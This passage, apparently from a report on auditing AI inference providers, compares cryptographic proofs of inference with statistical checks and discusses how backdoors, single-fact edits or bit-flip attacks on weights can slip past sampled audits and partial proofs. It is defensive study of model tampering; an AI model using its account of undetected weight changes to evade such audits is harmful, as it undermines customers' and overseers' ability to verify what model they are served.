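2. For each answer, the provider expresses the model's calculation as equations and computes a proof that they hold for the committed weights.
3. The customer verifies the proof, which takes much less work than the original calculation.

A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret. Unlike attestation, these proofs don't require trust in the maker of the server's chips. But a commitment, like a signature, can't be used to detect changes made to the weights before it was created.

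Many of these systems use sumcheck, which verifies a very large sum by testing it at random points that the prover can't predict. This makes it practically impossible for an attacker to choose errors that cancel out, as they can when the check is algorithm-based fault tolerance.

The main obstacle is the provider's computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (March 2026) measured zkLLM, an influential system from 2024, and reported that proving one run of Llama 2 7B took 388 seconds, while verification took 2.36 seconds.

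 The proof took up 183 KB.

Some published estimates overstate how long such proofs take. Ong and colleagues calculated that zkLLM would need 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from Llama 2 13B, by counting 986 seconds per token. But Karvonen and colleagues give 986 seconds as the time for the commitment and 803 seconds as the time to prove one run of the model. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time for this model at 30.2 picoseconds per weight and token, or about 0.4 seconds per token. That and the 803 seconds agree if one run covers about 2,000 tokens, in which case the whole answer would take minutes to prove.

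*Sable* also reports the newest timing, for its own system, which takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per weight per token for Qwen2.5-32B on one GPU. That is about 0.02 seconds per token. A 500-token answer would take roughly 10 seconds if the time grows in proportion to the length. Part of the improvement over zkLLM comes from a faster GPU. The proofs cover every rounding step, so they need no tolerance for honest variation, but the provider has to run exactly the calculation that the proof describes. The proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, which matters little for public weights but rules them out for a company that wants to keep its weights secret.

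| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | A100 GPU | About 0.4 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 32 CPU threads | 6.5 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One GPU | About 0.02 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | H100 GPU | About 0.02 s |

The DeepProve figure comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which measured 104 seconds for a text of 16 tokens. Longer texts take less time per token, since going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the total time by only about 1.8. The Attestable figure comes from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which reports 53 tokens per second in an early benchmark. By mid-August, Attestable had not said which proof system it uses, so outsiders couldn't review what its proofs guarantee.

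A provider can save most of this time by proving only a small part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method in which the provider commits to all the model's intermediate results and then reveals those along a path that the customer selects. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification 12.4 milliseconds, with about 3.4 MB of data to send. This is a good way to catch a provider that runs a different model, but a change to a few weights would probably lie off the chosen path and go unnoticed.

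### Changes that affect only rare inputs

All the statistical tests above work best when a change affects most answers. Quantization and ordinary fine-tuning alter nearly every weight, so even a prompt consisting of the letter "x" can reveal them. A backdoor or an edit to a single fact may leave the answers to the test prompts almost unchanged.

Side effects sometimes reveal such a change. Comparing sampled answers might well detect ROME edits as disruptive as those Mao and colleagues made to Llama 3, but probably wouldn't detect the bit-flip attack TFL. Any change to the weights may still shift the log probabilities slightly, but an outsider can't detect a shift smaller than the normal variation between servers. The log-probability experiments used models altered by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding random noise, so the results don't show how well the method would detect a knowledge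 edit or a backdoor.

Rechecking real customers' requests has an advantage over using fixed prompts, because the sample can include the rare inputs that trigger a change. But the sample has to be large. If a change affects one request in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of including an affected one. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 300,000 requests. Rerunning them would cost $450 at 500 tokens per answer and $3 per million tokens.

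The auditor also has to notice the affected answer among the unaffected ones, and averaging can hide it. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that made the server pick at random between the two most probable tokens 1% of the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap didn't reveal the fault, but counting only gaps above the 99.99th percentile revealed it reliably with 10,000 tokens.

Honest runs also produce large gaps. For the same model, one token in 10,000 from honest runs had a gap of at least 0.91 when the provider and auditor used the same setup. In one test with different GPU types, the figure was 6.53. A single odd token is therefore weak evidence of tampering. The auditor can send the same request several more times and compare the answers with those from the trusted copy, because a planted answer should keep coming back while rounding errors should vary from run to run.

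A cryptographic proof of the full calculation avoids this uncertainty, because it fails if the provider used any weights other than the committed ones, however small the change. But it covers only the answers that come with a proof. If the provider proves one answer in a hundred, chosen at random, a change that affects a single request has a 99% chance of going undetected.
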